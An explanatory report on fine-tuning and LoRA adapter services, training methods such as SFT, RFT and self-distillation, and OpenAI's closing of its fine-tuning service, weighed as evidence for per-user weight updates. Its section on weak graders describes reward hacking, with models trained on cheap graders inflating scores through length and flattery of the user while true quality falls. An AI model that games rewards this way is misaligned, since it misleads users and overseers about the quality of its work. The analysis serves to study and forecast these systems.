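# Fine-tuning and adapter-serving services as signals of per-user weight updates

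## What are fine-tuning and adapter services, and what would a per-user weight update be?

A fine-tuning service trains an existing language model further on data a customer supplies, and gives that customer a version that behaves differently from the one everyone else uses. An insurer might buy one so that the model sorts claims into the insurer's own categories. An adapter service does the same thing more cheaply by leaving the original model unchanged, storing each customer's changes in a small separate file, and applying the right file when a request comes in. The customer is usually an organisation, which may have thousands of users, the individual people who type the questions and read the answers.

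The technique does not require the customer to be that large. A provider could in principle train a separate small file for each person who uses its assistant, and update the file as that person keeps using it. The fine-tuning market is a sensible place to look for early evidence of whether providers will do this, because they would need cheap training, short waits and servers that can hold a great many customised models.

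### Changing the weights, or adding to the prompt

A language model computes its answers using billions of numbers called weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 independent experts, describes a weight as the strength of one connection between the nodes of a neural network. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes mistakes. The first stage, pre-training, takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training on narrower material. In the report's example, developers train a general model further on a large collection of radiological images.

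For a customer, the base model is the model the service starts from, and all customers share it. Its developer has often already turned it into a chat assistant. Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download, so other companies can sell training on these open-weight models. Open-weight models made up over half of commercially available foundation models in April 2025, according to the OECD's *Balancing innovation transparency and risk in open weight models*.

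After training, a model's weights normally stay fixed, and conversations don't change them. A provider can then make the model treat one user differently in two ways. If the user is a vegetarian, the provider can store a note saying so and add it to the prompt, the text that the model receives with each request. This is text memory, and deleting the note removes its effect. The provider can also train the model on the user's past conversations until it suggests vegetarian meals without a note.

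With text memory, a model gives an answer *y* with probability p(*y* | *x*, *h*; θ), where *x* is the question, *h* the stored history and θ the shared weights. *DPPM* (2026), which proposes keeping a person's history in an adapter, instead gives the probability as p(*y* | *x*; θ ⊕ Λ), where Λ is a set of changes applied to the shared weights. Whatever remains of the history is in Λ rather than in the input.

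*From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) notes that most attempts to fit a model to one person have used the prompt. The model must then process notes about the person again at every request, and those notes take up room in the prompt. A weight change takes up no room there, but its effects are much harder to confine. *User as Engram* (2026) points out that a typical per-user adapter affects every computation the model performs, even on text unrelated to the user. Its experiments also indicate that a model can recall facts put into such an adapter without readily reasoning over them. *Substrate Asymmetry in User-Side Memory* (2026) reports that adapters reproduce a person's style well, but that the model then answers confidently about matters the person's data never covered.

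### How small an adapter is

Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, started from a storage problem. GPT-3, OpenAI's large model of the time, had 175 billion weights and took up 350 gigabytes. Ordinary fine-tuning changes all of them, so a hundred customised versions would need 35 terabytes. Hu and colleagues guessed that the useful part of the change is much simpler than the matrix it applies to, and they built that guess into the method. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, replaces a weight matrix W with

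W' = W + sBA

W stays fixed, and training adjusts only B and A. If W has *d* rows and *k* columns, then B has *d* rows and *r* columns, and A has *r* rows and *k* columns. Their product has the same shape as W, but together they contain far fewer numbers. The rank *r* limits how many independent directions the change can have. The scaling factor *s* sets the strength of the change (Hu and colleagues use a constant divided by *r*). Before training, A holds random numbers and B holds zeros, so BA is zero and the customised model starts out identical to the base model.

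A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has 16,777,216 weights. At rank 8, B and A together have 8 × (4,096 + 4,096) = 65,536, or 1/256 as many. An adapter that covers two such matrices in each of 32 layers has 64 × 65,536 = 4,194,304 weights, or parameters. At two bytes each, they take up about 8.4 megabytes, roughly the size of a few photographs. *Does Every User Need a Private Lora?* (Sui, Malla and colleagues, 2026) gives the same figures, 4.19 million parameters and 8.39 megabytes per user, for private adapters on the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model.

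A million such adapters would take up 8.4 terabytes, a quarter of what Hu and colleagues estimated for a hundred full copies of GPT-3. So storage alone is a poor reason to doubt that per-user updates will come.

Real adapters can be much larger. Thinking Machines Lab's *LoRA Without Regret* found that adapters did clearly worse when they covered only the attention matrices, the part of each layer that relates words to one another, than when they covered the other matrices as well. On a model with 8 billion parameters, the lab counted 0.70 billion adapter parameters at rank 256 with every layer type covered. Scaled down to rank 8, that is about 22 million parameters, or 44 megabytes. In the same experiments, LoRA matched full fine-tuning on small and medium datasets but fell behind once the data exceeded what the adapter could hold. One person's history is small by these standards, so capacity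 probably wouldn't limit a private adapter.

It is unclear how much of a user's adapter is specific to that user. Sui and colleagues compared adapters that had been fitted separately to different users and found that most of each one was shared with the others. On four tasks, 32 directions learned from one group of users accounted for 54% to 68% of the "energy" (a measure of the amount of change) in other users' adapters, compared with under 1% for random directions. Their system keeps the common part in a shared store of about 151 megabytes and fits only eight numbers (16 bytes) to each user.

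An operator can run an adapter in two ways. It can add sBA to W beforehand, which adds no time per request but limits that copy of the model to one customer. Or it can keep the two separate and add their outputs during each request, so that one loaded base model can serve many customers. This second method is called multi-adapter serving. IBM's product documentation page *Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) fine tuning* describes such an arrangement, in which the customer deploys one base model and uses it with different adapters.

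### Three tests for a per-user weight update

A per-user weight update is a change to a model's weights that comes from one person's data, is used only for that person, and lasts beyond the session that produced the data.

Text memory changes no weights, so the tests do not apply to it. When a developer trains its public assistant on many users' conversations, the change lasts, but it is a shared update because it draws on many people's data and serves many people. Corporate fine-tuning is usually shared in the same way, on a smaller scale. Thinking Machines Lab's Tinker, for example, is a hosted service that runs customers' training on the lab's hardware. *One Year of Tinker* (2026) explains that customers keep their own data and write their own training program, which calls four functions to generate text, compute the adjustments, apply them to the weights and save the result. The lab offers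 models of 4 billion to 1 trillion parameters and promises never to train on customers' content. A company that uses Tinker to build a support assistant gets weights that are private to the company, not to each user.

If a hobbyist trains a model on her own letters through the same service and keeps the result for herself, that update passes all three tests. So per-user weight updates already exist in the literal sense, for people with the skill and patience to arrange them. It is still unclear whether providers will make them routinely for people who don't know what an adapter is.

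Researchers have done a version of this for some time. In *Democratizing Large Language Models via Personalized Parameter-Efficient Fine-tuning*, Tan, Zeng and colleagues (2024) proposed one adapter per user. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a task, such as tagging films or writing headlines, using other people's data. Then they froze the model and trained a separate adapter on the history of each of about 100 very active users. The users share the frozen model, but each user's adapter meets every criterion for a per-user weight update.

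*WASP* (Xie, Liao and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder case because its system does no training on the individual. A second network, trained beforehand on many people, takes a user's latest interactions, updates a compact record of that user, and generates a new LoRA adapter in a single pass. Although other people's data shaped that network, the adapter differs from other users' only because of this user's interactions, its underlying record persists, and nobody else uses it, so it seems right to count it as a per-user weight update. An earlier system, P2P, also generates adapters from a user's profile, but in the setup that Sui and colleagues tested, it made one for each query and kept nothing afterwards, so it doesn't meet the requirement that the update last.

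### Whose model, and how often it changes

Any of these services can be classified by whose data and model it involves (everyone's, one organisation's or one person's) and how often the weights change (once, on a schedule or continuously). The table gives an example of each combination, some of them hypothetical.

| | Once | On a schedule | Continuously |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | An open-weight model that its developer releases and leaves alone | A public assistant with a new version every few months | A public assistant that trains on conversations as they arrive |
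| One organisation | One tuning job on an insurer's old claims | The same job, repeated monthly on new claims | A company model that trains on staff corrections as they come in |
| One person | The adapters of Tan and colleagues | An adapter that a provider retrains every night | The adapters of Xie and colleagues |

The differences between the columns are a matter of degree. Xie and colleagues can set their system to skip updates that would change little. It compares how well the personalised and base models predict each new exchange, adds up the cases where the personal adapter does worse than it should, and writes a new adapter only when the total crosses a threshold. A user with steady habits might go a long time without a new adapter.

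Commercial services can also move along one scale without moving along the other. A provider that goes from monthly to hourly updates of a shared model has shown that it can update quickly, but this is little evidence of whether it wants to update person by person. *On the Scaling of PEFT* (Mind Lab, 2026) does argue for the bottom row, with millions of lasting personal models on one strong shared base. (PEFT, parameter-efficient fine-tuning, is the family of methods that includes LoRA.) Mind Lab builds infrastructure for training and serving adapters, so it has a stake in the idea. Its claim is still fairly modest, in that an adapter would carry preferences, skills and habits of tool use, while facts and documents would stay in outside memory.

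### When an observation counts as a signal

A signal is an observation that is more likely if routine per-user weight updates are coming than if they are not. Bayes' rule, written in odds, gives the size of the shift:

odds afterwards = odds before × (chance of the observation if the change is coming ÷ chance of it if not)

Suppose someone thinks the change has a 20% probability, or odds of 1 to 4. If she then observes something three times as likely if the change is coming as if it isn't, her odds become 3 to 4 and her probability rises to about 43%. These numbers and those below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the true ones.

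The second half of the ratio is harder to estimate, because it depends on what else could have produced the observation. For example, a company might announce a server that runs a thousand adapters at once. Per-user updates would need such a server, but a provider with a thousand corporate customers would build one too, so the announcement is only weak evidence. If the chance of seeing it is 90% with per-user updates and 80% without them, the same person's estimate rises from 20% to 22%.

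The absence of a signal is also evidence. If a product launch had a 60% chance of appearing by now if the hypothesis is true and a 20% chance if it is false, its absence halves the odds, lowering a 20% probability to about 11%. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the observations are independent. Two independent signals, each three times as likely if the hypothesis is true, would raise 20% to 69%. But cheap training and servers that host many adapters both follow in part from LoRA, so treating them as two full signals would count some of the same evidence twice.

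Six kinds of observation bear on the forecast. The plainest is availability, meaning who sells weight changes, on which models, and to whom. Availability mostly tracks corporate demand, so an offer to individuals would be stronger evidence than another offer to businesses. Price and turnaround time (the wait between submitting data and having the changed model answer requests) determine whether an update for one person could pay for itself, though both also improve whenever chips and software improve. Automation matters because no provider can have an engineer review each of several million training runs, but companies also have good reasons to automate a few hundred. Serving capacity has the weakness already described.

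Measured benefit differs somewhat from the other five because it bears on whether a provider would have any reason to offer per-user weights. Cheap, fast private weights are of little use if stored notes work as well. The evidence comes largely from academic benchmarks, which can be narrow. Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their tests cover a single task for each user, whereas a personal assistant would have to handle everything its user asks.

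## How do supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning turn customer data into changed weights?

A customer has to supply training material before a provider can change a model's weights for them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) requires example answers for the model to copy. Reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) requires questions and a grader, which is a program or model that scores the model's answers. A company with a well-defined task can usually put together one or the other. Routine per-user weight updates depend on individuals being able to do so too, which is much less clear.

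### Copying example answers

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning*, a guide to the service that OpenAI is now closing, instructs the customer to upload a file in which each line holds a prompt and the answer it should get. An insurer's file might pair each claim's text with its correct category.

Training goes through each answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At every position, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given the prompt *x* and the correct tokens so far. The loss measures how improbable the model found the right ones:

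L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; θ)

If the model gave the correct token a 10% chance, that token adds 2.30 to the loss. At 50% it adds 0.69, and at 100% it adds nothing. The training program then computes the gradient, ∇L, which contains one number per trainable weight and shows how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up slightly. It moves each weight a small step the other way:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

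The learning rate η sets the size of the step. One step usually averages over a batch of examples, and the program may go through the whole file several times. If the service trains a LoRA adapter, training changes only the adapter's weights. In the workshop *Model-Maxxing*, Bigio (2025), a member of OpenAI's developer-experience team, described the company's hosted training as working this way.

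The data requirements are low. OpenAI accepted files with as few as 10 examples, saw improvements with 50 to 100, and advised customers to start with 50 good ones. If 50 made no difference, it told them to rethink the task before adding more. Harder tasks need more data. Bigio recalled a customer whose assistant had to choose among 120 functions, which took roughly 20 to 200 examples per function. The customer had no substantial labelled data, so the team had GPT-4 label real commands and write new ones to match known function calls. The tuned model came within 2% of GPT-4's performance and answered much faster.

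These minimums are only a weak signal of per-user updates. OpenAI chose them for businesses, whose 50 examples all show the same narrow task. One person's 50 most recent requests might include a recipe, a tax question and a letter to a landlord.

### Scoring the model's own answers

In RFT, the customer doesn't have to write the answers. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* describes a loop in which the service takes a prompt from the customer's file, has the model answer it several times, scores each answer with the grader, and adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.

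The customer chooses the grader, and OpenAI's *Graders* documents several types. A string check returns 1 if the answer matches a reference and 0 if it doesn't, which is enough for a yes-or-no label. A text-similarity grader gives partial credit for wording close to the reference. A Python grader runs the customer's own code on the answer, for up to two minutes and without network access. A score-model grader uses a second language model to score the answer according to written instructions. A multigrader combines several scores with a formula.

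OpenAI's worked example uses a multigrader. The model has to answer questions about a fictional company's security policy with a label ("yes", "no" or "needs review") and a short explanation. A string check scores the label, a second model scores the explanation from 0 to 1, and the reward is the average of the two scores.

Suppose the model answers one of these questions four times. The first answer has the right label and a good explanation, so it earns 1. The second gets both wrong and earns 0. The third has the right label but a worthless explanation, and the fourth has the wrong label but a good explanation, so each earns 0.5. The training program must then turn these rewards into weight changes.

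A common way of doing this is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It compares each answer with the others in its group:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Here rᵢ is the reward of answer *i*, and Aᵢ is its advantage. The four rewards have a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of about 0.354, so the advantages are about 1.41, −1.41, 0 and 0. Every token in an answer gets that answer's advantage. Leaving aside some safeguards, the weights move in the direction

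(1/G) Σᵢ Aᵢ (1/|yᵢ|) Σₜ ∇ log p(yᵢ,ₜ | x, yᵢ,₁, …, yᵢ,ₜ₋₁; θ)

where G is the number of answers in the group and |yᵢ| is the length of answer *i*. The step makes the first answer more likely and the second less likely. The third and fourth have no effect, although they went wrong in quite different ways, because the customer's formula gave them the same score. The safeguards are a limit on how much a step can gain by changing one token's probability, and a penalty for moving too far from a reference copy of the model.

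*DeepSeekMath* shows that SFT fits the same general formula. The answers come from the dataset, and each has a coefficient of 1 in place of the advantage. SFT therefore pushes the model towards every example with equal weight and never pushes it away from any answer.

The GRPO formula also explains some of the practical advice about RFT. If all the answers in a group earn the same score, none is better than the average, so the weights get no useful update. OpenAI accordingly warned that a model with a 0% success rate on a task could not improve through RFT. A group also has to be large enough for a meaningful comparison, and *DeepSeekMath* used 64 answers per question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that dividing by the standard deviation biases training toward questions that the model nearly always gets right or wrong. In a group of eight answers,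 for example, a single right answer has an advantage of 2.65, but if four are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.

OpenAI has not disclosed its own algorithm. Its guide mentions only "policy-gradient updates", a broad family that includes GRPO. Bigio said only that the method was closely related to the one behind OpenAI's reasoning models.

RFT needs about as many prompts as SFT needs examples. OpenAI suggested starting with several dozen to a few hundred, and Bigio thought 40 to 80 could be useful if they were exceptionally clean. RFT seems to work mainly by making the model more consistent. When *DeepSeekMath* compared models before and after reinforcement learning, the majority answer across many attempts was right more often, but the chance that at least one attempt was right didn't increase. If this holds for personal data, RFT might make an assistant keep its replies short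 consistently, but would be a poor way to teach it the names of a user's children.

### Learning from a demonstration without copying it

During SFT, the model learns to predict each token in text that someone else wrote, but in use it continues its own text, so an early mistake can lead it into situations the examples never covered. Training on other people's text also tends to make the model lose earlier abilities, which is called forgetting. RFT avoids much of this because the model learns from its own answers, but it needs a grader.

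Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, found a way to learn from the model's own answers without a grader. Their method, self-distillation fine-tuning (SDFT), uses the model in two roles. The "student" sees only the question *x*. The "teacher" is the same model with a demonstration *c*, an expert's answer to that question, added to its prompt. The student writes an answer. For each token of that answer, the training program compares the student's probabilities with the teacher's, and it adjusts the student to bring the two closer. The basic loss is

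L(θ) = D_KL( p(· | x; θ) ‖ p(· | x, c) )

where D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are. (Shenfeld and colleagues got their best results with the two distributions swapped, and with a running average of the student's weights as the teacher.) The student ends up closer to how the model behaves when it has seen the demonstration, but it doesn't have to reproduce the expert's wording.

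The tests used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open-weight model with about 7 billion weights. In the tool-use task, the model was given a description of some software tools and had to produce the right call for a user's request. It got 42.9% right before training, 63.2% after SFT and 70.6% after SDFT. The table also gives the average score on six general benchmarks, which shows how much the model forgot.

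| Skill trained | New skill: base | New skill: SFT | New skill: SDFT | Earlier abilities: base | Earlier abilities: SFT | Earlier abilities: SDFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 42.9 | 63.2 | 70.6 | 65.5 | 56.0 | 65.4 |
| Science questions | 32.1 | 66.2 | 70.2 | 65.5 | 53.4 | 64.5 |
| Medical questions | 30.1 | 35.5 | 40.2 | 65.5 | 60.2 | 65.4 |

SFT on tool use damaged instruction following the most, lowering the score from 74.3 to 49.8. With SDFT, the score fell only to 71.9. Shenfeld and colleagues also trained one model on all three skills in turn. With SFT, the model lost each skill once training on the next began, while with SDFT it kept them. They acknowledge that SDFT doesn't eliminate forgetting.

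This matters for per-user updates because an assistant that retrains on its user every night would go through hundreds of rounds of training, far more than three. Khamis, Ji and colleagues (2026) point out in *iSDFT* that many small changes can add up to a large one even if each stays close to the current model. Their version moves the student only part of the way towards the teacher at each token and ties it to a frozen copy of the original model. This method learned the new task better than SDFT in seven of eight settings and equally well in the other. It also stayed within half a point of the base model in 73% of retention tests, compared with 52% for the best rival method. The tests covered two specialist tasks, so they don't show what a year of one person's updates would do.

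However, SDFT took about 2.5 times as much computation as SFT and four times as long. It did worse than SFT on a 3-billion-parameter model, because a model that small doesn't learn much from a demonstration in its prompt. Its advantage over SFT grew from four points at 7 billion parameters to seven at 14 billion, which is encouraging for providers with much larger models. But these experiments changed all of the model's weights, whereas a provider with millions of users would want to train small adapters.

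### What one person could supply

People produce some demonstrations without trying. A year of sent emails shows how someone writes, and SFT could use them directly. For most requests, though, the user asks the assistant because she doesn't have the answer, so she can't write the demonstration herself.

Users more often supply corrections. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, a study from Meta, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) classified the user messages in a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In multi-turn conversations, 26.5% of user messages were new attempts at a request that included some feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint. Only 1.25% expressed praise or satisfaction. At the 26.5% rate, a user would give 50 pieces of feedback in about 190 messages, which a regular user might send within a few weeks. These are averages, and Jin and colleagues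 found that some users give little feedback. Even 50 corrections would be spread across many subjects.

A model can use a user's correction to write a better answer, even though the correction doesn't contain the right one. Jin and colleagues had a model revise the answer that the user had complained about, then trained on the pair using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of a preferred answer relative to a rejected one. OpenAI's *Create fine-tuning job*, the technical reference for its service, lists DPO as a third method beside supervised and reinforcement fine-tuning. The model that Jin and colleagues trained followed instructions and matched users' preferences better than the baselines did. But all users shared the same update, because one model learned from everyone's conversations. A written summary of each user's preferences went into its prompt. The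 researchers also found it essential to filter the noisy data, partly by using a reward model to judge what each user would like and discard revisions that scored lower than the original.

Self-distillation can use feedback more directly. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) applies it to users' follow-up messages, with no explicit reward. When a follow-up was unrelated to the model's answer, the training signal was close to zero, which is reassuring because people often change the subject.

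Providers could also have a model write the missing demonstrations. To teach facts about disasters in 2025, Shenfeld and colleagues had GPT-5 write questions and answers from Wikipedia articles. The model trained with SDFT got 89% of test questions fully right when the teacher was given both the article and a worked answer, but 75% when the teacher was given the article alone. A provider could presumably turn someone's documents into practice questions this way. It would still need a reason to train on them, because the model scored 91% without this training when the right article was in its prompt.

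### The missing grader

RFT is harder to adapt to individuals. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning use cases* says that RFT needs a grader that can score answers without a person in the loop, and that it is the wrong tool for customers who can't build one. It also advises customers to rework any task on which two careful people often disagree. Personal preferences fit that rule poorly, because two careful people can want different things from the same email and both be right. It might be enough for one person's preferences to be consistent, but that isn't guaranteed either.

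Bigio tried RFT on his own email. He labelled about 600 messages with what he wanted done with them (such as glance at it, ignore it, or reply within some period) and trained on 150, with a string check as the grader. The results were disappointing. He doubted that he would give the same emails the same labels again, and thought this mattered more than the number of examples. With so few possible labels, the model could also get rewards by guessing. By contrast, on a chemistry task with definite answers, counting two kinds of bonding site in a molecule, RFT raised the model's score from about 65% to about 80%.

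During the workshop, Bigio also had a reasoning model write down his unstated preferences as notes for the prompt, and the scores hardly changed. The test was brief and improvised, and it used only one person's inbox. But since changing the weights and changing the prompt both failed, the labels seem the more likely problem, and a better training method wouldn't fix them.

Providers can also infer scores from what people do instead of asking for them. *User Preference Modeling for Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) uses a very simple keyword method. If the next message contains a word like "incorrect" or "redo", the previous answer loses a point, and words like "thanks" or "continue" earn it up to one point. The system shrinks the reward when the new message seems unrelated to the old one. It uses these scores to update a short list of numbers describing the user and leaves the model's weights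 unchanged. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, also derives rewards from its users' behaviour, but it pools them to train a shared model. Pooling averages out a lot of noise, an advantage a provider would lose by training on one person.

The amount of data may be less of an obstacle. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, trained a small mathematics model on a single problem, which it could usually solve before training. Its score on a standard test rose from 36.0% to 73.6%, the same score as training on about 1,200 problems produced. Many other single problems also brought large gains, including one whose reference answer was slightly wrong (12.8 instead of the more accurate 12.7).

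The model still had to answer copies of the one problem 1,024 times per training step, or about a million times over a thousand steps. Some of the gain came from correcting the format of the answers. Rewarding only variety, with no check for correctness, raised the score by 27.4 points. Apparently the model could already do most of the mathematics, and the training brought out that ability. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) supports this reading, as it found that one-example training worked only where the model was already strong at the kind of task. Many personal preferences may meet this condition. For example, a model can already write short, formal replies, and only needs training to give them to a user who wants them. But all of this evidence comes from problems with checkable answers.

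### What training does to a weak grader

A rough score can do for measuring a model and still be a bad thing to train on. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats the score from a model grader as a sum:

score = true quality + bias + noise

The reward is the sum of true quality and a bias that favors, among other things, long answers and flattery. Training raises this sum, but it can do so by increasing the bias while true quality stays flat or falls, which is called reward hacking.

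*Rubric Dropout* (2026) measured the effect by training models against a cheap grader and occasionally checking them with a better one that cost 20 times as much. The cheap grader's scores kept rising, while the better grader's scores peaked and then fell, by 22 points on a set of research questions. On a set of difficult health questions, the gap between the two graders widened from 29% to as much as 44%.

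A per-user update could be short enough to stop before the peak and avoid the damage, but finding the peak takes a better judge than the one used in training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) used three frontier models from different developers as judges and counted a criterion as met only if all three agreed. That works for medicine and science, where the models' verdicts can be compared with those of human experts. OpenAI likewise advised customers to watch for models that score well with the grader and badly with human experts.

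For a personal assistant, the user is the only expert. A grader that counts her thanks would probably reward flattery, which she might not notice because it is aimed at her. To catch it, the provider would have to ask her regularly to compare answers from the tuned and base models without telling her which was which. So a provider that wanted to start per-user updates soon would probably do better training on people's corrections and their own writing than running RFT on guesses about what pleased them.

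## Why is OpenAI closing its fine-tuning service, and what do other closed-model developers offer?

OpenAI will stop accepting fine-tuning jobs on 6 January 2027. Its main models are closed, meaning it doesn't share their weights, so customers can train them only through OpenAI or a partner such as Microsoft. If OpenAI no longer thinks businesses need their own weights, it may seem unlikely to make private weights for individuals.

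### How the service opened and closed

OpenAI opened self-serve fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023, letting customers order it without negotiating a contract. By April 2024, thousands of organisations had used it to train hundreds of thousands of models. OpenAI previewed RFT, which trains a model on its own graded answers, in December 2024. It opened RFT to verified organisations in May 2025 on o4-mini, a small reasoning model (The Decoder, *OpenAI adds new fine-tuning options for o4-mini and GPT-4.1*). OpenAI offered a 50% discount to customers who shared their datasets, according to its launch notice, *Fine-tuning updates*. These customers got private weights, but their data could also help OpenAI improve its future shared models.

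OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in steps. It shut out organisations that had never used fine-tuning on 7 May 2026, and those that hadn't run a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days on 2 July. The remaining customers can start jobs until 6 January.

OpenAI keeps a tuned model available until its base model shuts down. GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini all shut down on 14 January 2027, and their tuned versions will shut down with them. A customer who trains one of these models on 5 January will have it for nine days. Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026), a checklist from 4 December, still lists the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 shutdowns for January. OpenAI announced the shutdown three months ahead, although its policy sets a minimum of six months' notice for generally available models.

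OpenAI's public RFT service has, in effect, already ended after about seventeen months. It supported only o4-mini, and OpenAI scheduled that model and its tuned versions for shutdown on 23 October 2026 (*Deprecations*). By mid-November OpenAI no longer listed o4-mini among its upcoming shutdowns, which is consistent with the model having shut down on time. Active customers can still start supervised fine-tuning jobs, probably only on GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini.

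OpenAI never made fine-tuning generally available for GPT-5 or any newer model. In *Introducing AgentKit* (October 2025), it announced that RFT for GPT-5 was in private beta and that it was refining the feature with dozens of customers "before wider release". Beta customers could train the model to call their own tools at the right time. GPT-5 shuts down on 11 December 2026, and under OpenAI's general rule, any versions those customers trained should shut down with it.

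No GPT-6 model has been open to self-serve fine-tuning, because OpenAI released GPT-6 after it had begun winding down the service and had said it would add no more models. OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced an invitation-only programme for fine-tuning GPT-6 either, though it could have private arrangements with a few customers.

### Why a tuned model goes when its base does

Training fits a LoRA adapter to the weights of one base model. A new model has different weights, so the same adapter would have unpredictable effects on it. If the new model's matrices have different dimensions, the provider can't add the adapter to them. The customer has to train a new adapter on the new model, if the developer allows it.

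OpenAI directs customers to newer models without tuning. For example, it recommends replacing a tuned GPT-4.1 nano with GPT-5.4 nano. But OpenAI will shut down GPT-5.4 nano on 1 April 2027, so a customer who switched in October would have to move again about five months later.

A provider of per-user updates would face the same problem on a much larger scale. GPT-4.1 will have lasted 21 months and GPT-5 16. With a million private adapters, the provider would have to rebuild every one whenever it changed the base model, or keep the old model running for the users who depended on it. The old adapter alone isn't enough to build a new one, so rebuilding also means keeping each person's data or collecting enough new data to start again.

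### What customers can still tune elsewhere

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its own cloud platform, Foundry, and has been slower to end fine-tuning for them. As of May 2026, Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed supervised fine-tuning for the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models, and DPO, the method based on preferred answers, for most of them. It also listed RFT for o4-mini and, in an invitation-only private preview, for GPT-5.

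Foundry also lets customers take an OpenAI model they have already fine-tuned and tune it again on new examples. Microsoft calls this continuous fine-tuning, but the customer still has to choose the data and start each round. An organisation can use it to update its model on a schedule.

In June, Microsoft published a two-stage retirement plan for tuned models. The ordinary versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were due to retire in October 2026. Existing tuning customers could keep training them until at least April 2027 and run the tuned models until October 2027. On that schedule, companies already tuning on Foundry can still do RFT on o4-mini, months after OpenAI's own customers lost that option.

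Amazon has been adding fine-tuning options. In December 2025 it brought reinforcement fine-tuning (RFT) to Bedrock, its service for running models from several developers, starting with Amazon's own closed Nova models. In February 2026 it extended RFT to two open-weight models, one of them OpenAI's GPT OSS 20B.

Less information is public about Google and Anthropic. Sawers (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*, reported in May that business customers could still tune Google's Gemini through Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, and Anthropic's Claude through Amazon Bedrock. The article doesn't specify the models or methods, so it doesn't show how far these offers were behind the newest Gemini and Claude.

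| Developer of the model | Closed models open to tuning | Methods | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, directly | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Supervised, DPO | Active customers only; jobs end 6 January 2027 |
| OpenAI, through Microsoft | GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, o4-mini; GPT-5 by invitation | Supervised, DPO, RFT | Existing customers can train most of these until at least April 2027; no such date for GPT-5 |
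| Amazon | Nova | RFT | Available from December 2025 |
| Google | Gemini, through Vertex AI | Not specified | Available in May 2026 |
| Anthropic | Claude, through Amazon Bedrock | Not specified | Available in May 2026 |

The newest OpenAI models that customers could tune without an invitation, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini, came out in April 2025. They were about a year old when OpenAI announced that it would close its fine-tuning service, and they are now 20 months old. OpenAI has since moved through the whole GPT-5 series to GPT-6. With a personal assistant, a gap like this would force the user to choose between an old model tuned to her and a new one that was better at most things.

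### GitHub's private models for Copilot

GitHub, which Microsoft owns, came closer to running private updates on its customers' behalf. In September 2024 GitHub began a limited beta of custom models for Copilot, its coding assistant. An organisation chose which of its code repositories to train on. It could also let GitHub collect its developers' prompts and Copilot's responses for training.

GitHub already searched for relevant code and added it to the prompt in Copilot's chat feature, but this was too slow for the suggestions that appear while a developer is typing. Training put the organisation's habits into the weights, so the model could use them without a lookup.

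Once a customer started a job, the rest was largely automatic. The system copied the data to Microsoft's training service, set some aside for testing, and trained a LoRA adapter on the remainder. If the new model did better than the standard one on the test data, the system deployed it, deleted the temporary copy of the data and sent the customer's requests to the right adapter. The customer decided when to retrain, and each run began from GitHub's own base model. When GitHub upgraded that base and had tuning ready for it, the customer's next retraining would automatically use the new version.

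This last feature solves much of the retirement problem. GitHub didn't need to convert old adapters because it could train new ones on the code still in the organisation's repositories. A consumer assistant that stores its users' past conversations could retrain on those in the same way. Copilot's custom models were shared among an organisation's developers, so they weren't per-user updates, but the same steps could in principle run on one developer's code. It's less clear whether one developer produces enough code for this.

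GitHub doesn't appear to have announced either a general release or a closure of the product. In July 2026 the relevant topic page on its blog still showed only the 2024 beta announcement. Microsoft has since tuned a version of GPT-5 mini, called Raptor mini, for Copilot users in general, so the weight update is shared across users.

Changes in coding tools may have made custom models less useful. AI Engineer, which runs conferences for developers, published an account of a 2025 talk by Will Hang and Cathy Zhou of OpenAI's fine-tuning team. The account describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, inspects a codebase and runs commands as it works. An agent that can look up an internal library has less need to be trained on it. If that is why custom models didn't spread, personal weights may not spread either, since an assistant can look things up in a person's files and email.

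### OpenAI's reason and the alternatives

In its email to developers, which Sawers quotes, OpenAI attributed the decision to better base models. It said that models like GPT-5.5 were much better at following instructions and formats, that prompting was now cheaper and faster, and that it was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". This was a reversal from 2025, when OpenAI's report on using AI in business included fine-tuning among its seven main lessons.

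Some outsiders agree with at least part of the explanation. Rinat Abdullin, founder of the consultancy BitGN, wrote in a LinkedIn post quoted in Sawers's article that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow compared with giving a strong model the right context and tools. The argument is most convincing for tasks like sorting messages or keeping to a template, because a format that once took 50 examples to teach may now take only a sentence.

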